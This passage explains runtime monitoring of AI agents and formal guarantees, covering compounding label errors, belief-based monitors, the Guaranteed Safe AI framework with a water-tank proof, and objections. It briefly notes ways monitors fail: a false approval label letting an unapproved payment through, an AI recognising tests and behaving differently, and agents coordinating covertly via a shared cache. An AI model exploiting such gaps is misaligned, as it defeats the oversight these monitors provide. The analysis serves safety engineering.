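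The temporal operators can make small labelling errors much worse. Suppose the monitor labels p wrongly at 1% of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This has different effects on different requirements:

- If p holds at every step, the monitor still has a 63% chance of reporting a violation of G p.
- If p never holds, the monitor has a 63% chance of reporting that the agent has fulfilled F p. Because this verdict is final, it may then stop watching.
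- If the rule is G(pay → O approved), one false "approved" label unlocks every later payment. An agent that pays at the hundredth step without approval has a 63% chance of getting past the monitor, even if the monitor recognises every payment.

On an endless run, both labels would keep appearing whatever the agent does, so with probability 1 the recorded run would satisfy F p and GF p and violate G p and FG p. We would therefore learn nothing about the agent from checking these formulas.

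Better sources of labels help most. Agent-C, for instance, looks up an order's owner in the shop's database instead of inferring it from the conversation. A monitor can also wait for two alarms in a row. Over 100 harmless steps, this reduces the chance of a false alarm from 63% to about 1% if the errors are independent. But a leak takes only one message, so such a monitor would nearly always miss it.

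### Monitoring degrees of belief

A monitor can also keep track of how strong the evidence is. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, a paper from a 2026 AAAI symposium, replace the truth value of each proposition with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r observations for a proposition and s against it, the usual values are

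belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With nine observations for and nine against, belief and disbelief are both 0.45 and uncertainty is 0.1. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

For "always" and "eventually", the monitor combines the values from successive steps and compares the resulting belief with a threshold. Herd and colleagues tried three ways of combining the values on invented sequences of 80 steps. In one sequence, a vehicle's belief that its situation is safe stays high, drops suddenly as if a camera had briefly misclassified something, and then recovers. With a threshold of 0.8, "always safe" counted as satisfied under two of the methods and violated under the third.

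Herd and colleagues regard this as a choice for the designer, who can make the monitor more or less tolerant. But a real danger that lasted only a moment could cause the same drop. Suppose a monitor adds up all observations and starts with 60 in favour of "safe". Belief falls below 0.8 only after 14 observations in a row against it. With 600 in favour, it takes 149, so a long good record delays the alarm. A tolerant monitor therefore checks "safe on balance", which may still hold after one dangerous second, instead of "always safe". That is the wrong requirement to check when a single violation does serious harm.

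### "Always" about harm in the world

Even when a tool call is labeled correctly, it may not have the intended effect. If the drain is stuck, an agent at the waterworks can satisfy "whenever the tank is nearly full, send the command to open the drain" without preventing the overflow, which is what people care about.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to state and prove requirements about such effects. Their approach has three parts:

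- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The risks it allows should ideally come from collective deliberation.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In harder cases it can be an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out in a footnote that "safety" here has its broad AI meaning and can include any important requirement.

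They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. A car that has driven a million miles without an accident may do worse once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

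A simplified waterworks shows what the three parts do. The specification is G(level ≤ 100), with the level in cubic metres. The world model contains these assumptions:

- At most 4 cubic metres flow in per minute.
- The sensor is wrong by at most 3 cubic metres.
- The drain opens within two minutes of a command and then removes 6 cubic metres per minute.

The agent reads the sensor every minute and orders the drain to open when the reading reaches 80. The drain then stays open until the tank is half empty.

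The verifier has to consider the worst case. If a reading is below 80, the true level is below 83. One minute later it is below 87, and if the reading has now reached 80, the agent sends the command. The level can rise by another 8 before the drain opens, so it stays below 95. After that it falls, because more water leaves than enters. The tank never overflows in any run of the model, which limits how bad the weather can be without predicting it.

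If a storm brings 8 cubic metres per minute, the same calculation gives 83 + 8 + 16 = 107, and the tank can overflow before the drain opens. The proof is still correct, but its assumed limit on inflow is false. Raising that limit to 8 would include the storm, but then no agent could meet the specification with this drain, because water could enter faster than it leaves indefinitely. The designer would at least learn from the failed proof that the tank needs a larger drain.

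### Objections and replies

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, and the physical world is not a system of symbols. Engineers can prove that a lander's software follows its design, but the proof doesn't cover a torn parachute. Similarly, a proof about a car's planning software doesn't establish that the output of its cameras is accurate.

This objection is strongest against promises of absolute certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues claim less, because their guarantee is relative to a world model and may be a probability. But their definition requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. The verifier cannot check this condition, because it has access only to the model.

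A second objection is complexity. A few numbers can describe a water tank, but the AI disasters people fear most involve human bodies and minds. Proving that a DNA synthesizer will never produce a dangerous virus would require predicting what any new sequence does in the human body, which no existing model can do. The specification is also harder to write. "Never cause harm to a human" requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when no single one is adequate.

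Advocates reply that they do not expect formal methods to deliver every desirable safety property. Many failures today happen because people break design rules that engineers already know, for instance when a company leaves a security hole open for years. Stating these rules formally and proving that systems follow them would prevent such failures without any new physics. This is a good argument for verifying software and the interfaces between machines, but it does not solve the problem of the unknown virus.

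By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement in first-order logic has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. This does not imply, as some advocates argue, that every safety property a system really has must also have a proof. Suppose the axioms for the waterworks allow a storm that brings 8 cubic metres per minute, but no such storm ever comes. The tank then never overflows, but no proof of this exists, because the axioms also allow a world in which it does. A proof would need a further axiom that excludes the storm, and only knowledge of the weather can justify that axiom.

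Designers can monitor the assumptions they have written down. "At most 4 cubic metres flow in per minute" is an always property, so a flow meter can report the first minute in which the inflow exceeds that limit, perhaps in time for an operator to act. SOTERIA monitors tools in the same way and stops the run if a result contradicts a tool's contract, because the proof of the plan relied on that contract. Monitoring does not help with assumptions that designers did not notice they were making. For example, if they model two agents as isolated but both can write to the same cache, the agents may exchange messages there, and a proof that they never coordinate would not cover those messages.
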